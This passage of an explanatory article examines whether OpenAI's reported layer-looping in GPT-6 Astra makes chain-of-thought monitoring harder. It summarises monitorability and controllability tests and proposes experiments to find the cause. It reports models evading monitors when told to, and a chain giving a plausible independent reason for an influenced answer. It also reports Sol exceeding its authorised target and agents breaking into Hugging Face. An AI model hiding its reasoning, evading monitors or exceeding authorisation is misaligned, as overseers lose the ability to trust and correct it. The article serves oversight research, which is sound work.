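Other writers disagree about how settled the matter is. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, still called the architecture a rumour a week after the report. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture to let models think for longer before each token. The looping is therefore likely but unconfirmed, and none of these accounts establishes the number of loops.

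Astra still writes a chain of thought. OpenAI measured the length and content of its chains, although Kahn describes the final answer as the only text a looped model produces. Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that does more computation before each token may need fewer tokens.

### Is looping different from adding layers?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the change, if real, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an investigation into a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The investigation relied heavily on the agents' written chains of thought.

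Several other critics were more worried about later models than about Astra. They told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability that includes technical specifications.

Scott Alexander defends part of Pachocki's reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of eight layers of processing. An ordinary eight-layer model does as much processing between tokens, and developers have been making ordinary models deeper for years without protest. For illustration, Alexander supposes that GPT-4 had 120 layers and that Astra has the equivalent of 180.

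Alexander is right about opaque serial depth, because that measure ignores whether layers share weights. He adds that a repeated layer is worth less than a new one, since it gives the model no extra room for knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent of 0.46 suggests that running two layers three times would be worth about 3.3 separate layers. Alexander's model would then predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 5.3 layers, despite its depth of eight. If the exponent holds for large models, a developer who adds loops instead of layers gets more opaque serial depth for the same quality of prediction.

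We can also infer little about later models from the comparison with ordinary layers. Adding layers means training a larger model, but adding loops may not, since Huginn still works when a user asks for more loops than usual. A developer could therefore quickly deepen a looped model. One limit is that each extra loop uses computation that could have gone into writing more tokens, which Alexander thinks is why OpenAI settled on a small number of loops. Kahn reports that looping can cut computing power by 50 to 90%, but Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models did worse than ordinary ones for the same training computation.

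Pachocki's figure compares Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't establish how Astra's depth compares with Sol's. If Sol is as deep as GPT-4, Astra is at most twice as deep as Sol, but if Sol is only half as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol. If Sol is already twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra is no deeper than Sol, and depth can't explain any difference between them.

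Even doubling a model's depth can matter a good deal. On Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line, a 24-layer model can track more than five times as many shuffles as a 12-layer one, although most tasks would probably gain less from the added depth.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol but better aligned, in the sense that it stays more reliably within the limits it is given.

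In the monitorability tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The monitor might be asked whether a hint changed Astra's answer, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behavior when it occurred with how often it correctly reports that the behavior didn't occur, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

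A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains, some of them empty, that leave out the evidence the monitor needs. The gap largely closed in three of the test environments when both models wrote long chains. It remained in two others because Astra's chain contained a plausible independent reason for an answer that the experimenters had influenced. A monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

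The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. First, Astra writes less than Sol at the same reasoning setting, so comparing chains of equal length means comparing Astra at a higher setting with Sol at a lower one. Second, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which may be more accurate at interpreting its own style than Astra's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's.

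The table gives some of the other results in the system card. The mathematics horizon is how long humans take to solve competition problems that a model solves with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics horizon without CoT (AISI), minutes | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, a test for clinical use, score | 60.5 | 64.7 |
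| Followed instructions about how to write its CoT, % | 16.1 | 60.9 |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work, % | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Serious misalignment flags per 10,000 coding tasks | 13.5 | 6.3 |

The third row measures controllability, or how well the model follows instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. The chains ran from 750 to 1,250 tokens. OpenAI regards high controllability as a warning sign, because observers have less reason to trust a chain that the model can shape at will. Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding detection when testers told it to, although OpenAI saw no evidence that it could hide the long reasoning that harder tasks require.

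OpenAI stresses in its overview that the findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to avoid detection. This is true of the evidence on evasion, but monitorability also fell in the tests without that pressure.

The coding figures are weaker evidence of better alignment than they look, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the chain of thought. A model that writes down less could be flagged less often without behaving any better. The office figures are more convincing because they count outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions. OpenAI also reports that in another test based on actions, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. So alignment probably improved, at least under test conditions.

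### Why one release can't identify the cause

Looping could explain much of this. With more computation before each token, Astra would need to write less, and the monitor would have less to read. The almost ninefold rise in the mathematics horizon fits this explanation, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Raschka notes that a larger ordinary model could produce the same pattern. Different training could too, as GPT-2's results on ProsQA show. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The system card gives no parameter counts, so it doesn't show whether Astra is larger than Sol, or by how much.

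GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, got 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, although OpenAI found no clear improvement in its cybersecurity skills. This suggests that new training methods, not greater ability, produced part of the alignment gain. GPT-6 Sol's controllability was 23.2%, much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's. But we can't use GPT-6 Sol to separate the effects of looping from those of training unless we know whether it also loops its layers.

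OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability. It found that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. Controllability was also rising before Astra, from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. Both facts suggest that training matters, but neither rules out looping as a cause. OpenAI also found that controllability rises with the ability to work without a chain of thought. If looping strengthens that ability, it could raise controllability indirectly.

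Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to models becoming more capable, not to architecture, according to Gizmodo. His explanation has the same difficulty, because looping may have helped make Astra more capable, in which case the two explanations overlap.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October. Understanding AI reports that the three had raised concerns about models becoming able to conceal their thinking. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

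### A comparison that could identify it

A developer could find out what looping does by training three models that differ only in their layers.

| Model | Separate layers | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 40 |
| Looped | 40 | 80 |
| Deeper | 80 | 80 |

All three models would train on the same text and go through the same reinforcement learning. The looped and deeper models use about twice as much computation per token, so a second copy of the ordinary model should train on twice as much text. Comparing that copy with the looped model would show whether the looped model's gains come only from its extra training computation.

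Each model would then attempt the same problems with and without a chain of thought. When the models answer without one, the looped model should be compared mainly with the deeper model, which does the same amount of computation per token. When they write a chain of thought, the ordinary model can produce about 1,000 tokens with the computation either of the others needs for 500. A monitor would then have less to read from the looped model, even if its tokens were just as informative. Researchers should therefore repeat the monitoring tests with chains of equal length, using a monitor that isn't one of the three models.

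The possible results point to different causes:

- If only the looped model is harder to monitor, the cause is something specific to looping.
- If the looped and deeper models are both harder to monitor than the ordinary one, the likely cause is depth, as Alexander's argument implies.
- If all three become equally hard to monitor during reinforcement learning, the cause is probably the training.

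To check the last possibility, the developer would have to test saved copies of each model from before, during and after reinforcement learning. If monitorability fell faster in the looped model than in the others, looping and reinforcement learning would be acting together to reduce it.

Training three models of Astra's size would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead train them at several smaller sizes, with more than one run at each size, and see whether the differences between them grow with size. It could also run Astra with fewer loops, which would keep the weights and training the same. That test would be fair only if Astra had been trained with different numbers of loops, as Huginn was.

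### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't judge a claim about looping from benchmark scores and a single depth ratio. They would need the following information about both the new model and the one before it:

- which layers repeat, how many times they repeat in training and in use, and the highest number of loops that the developer has tested;
- opaque serial depth, in the form that Sheffield and colleagues recommend;
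- the number of parameters and the computation used for training and for each token, as ratios if the exact figures are secret;
- the changes to the training data and to reinforcement learning;
- accuracy without a chain of thought, and monitorability at several chain lengths, for the looped model and its controls.

Independent testers would also need to read the unedited chains of both models. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on some long tasks. Apollo Research, another outside group that tested Astra, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead when comparing how often the models mentioned being tested.
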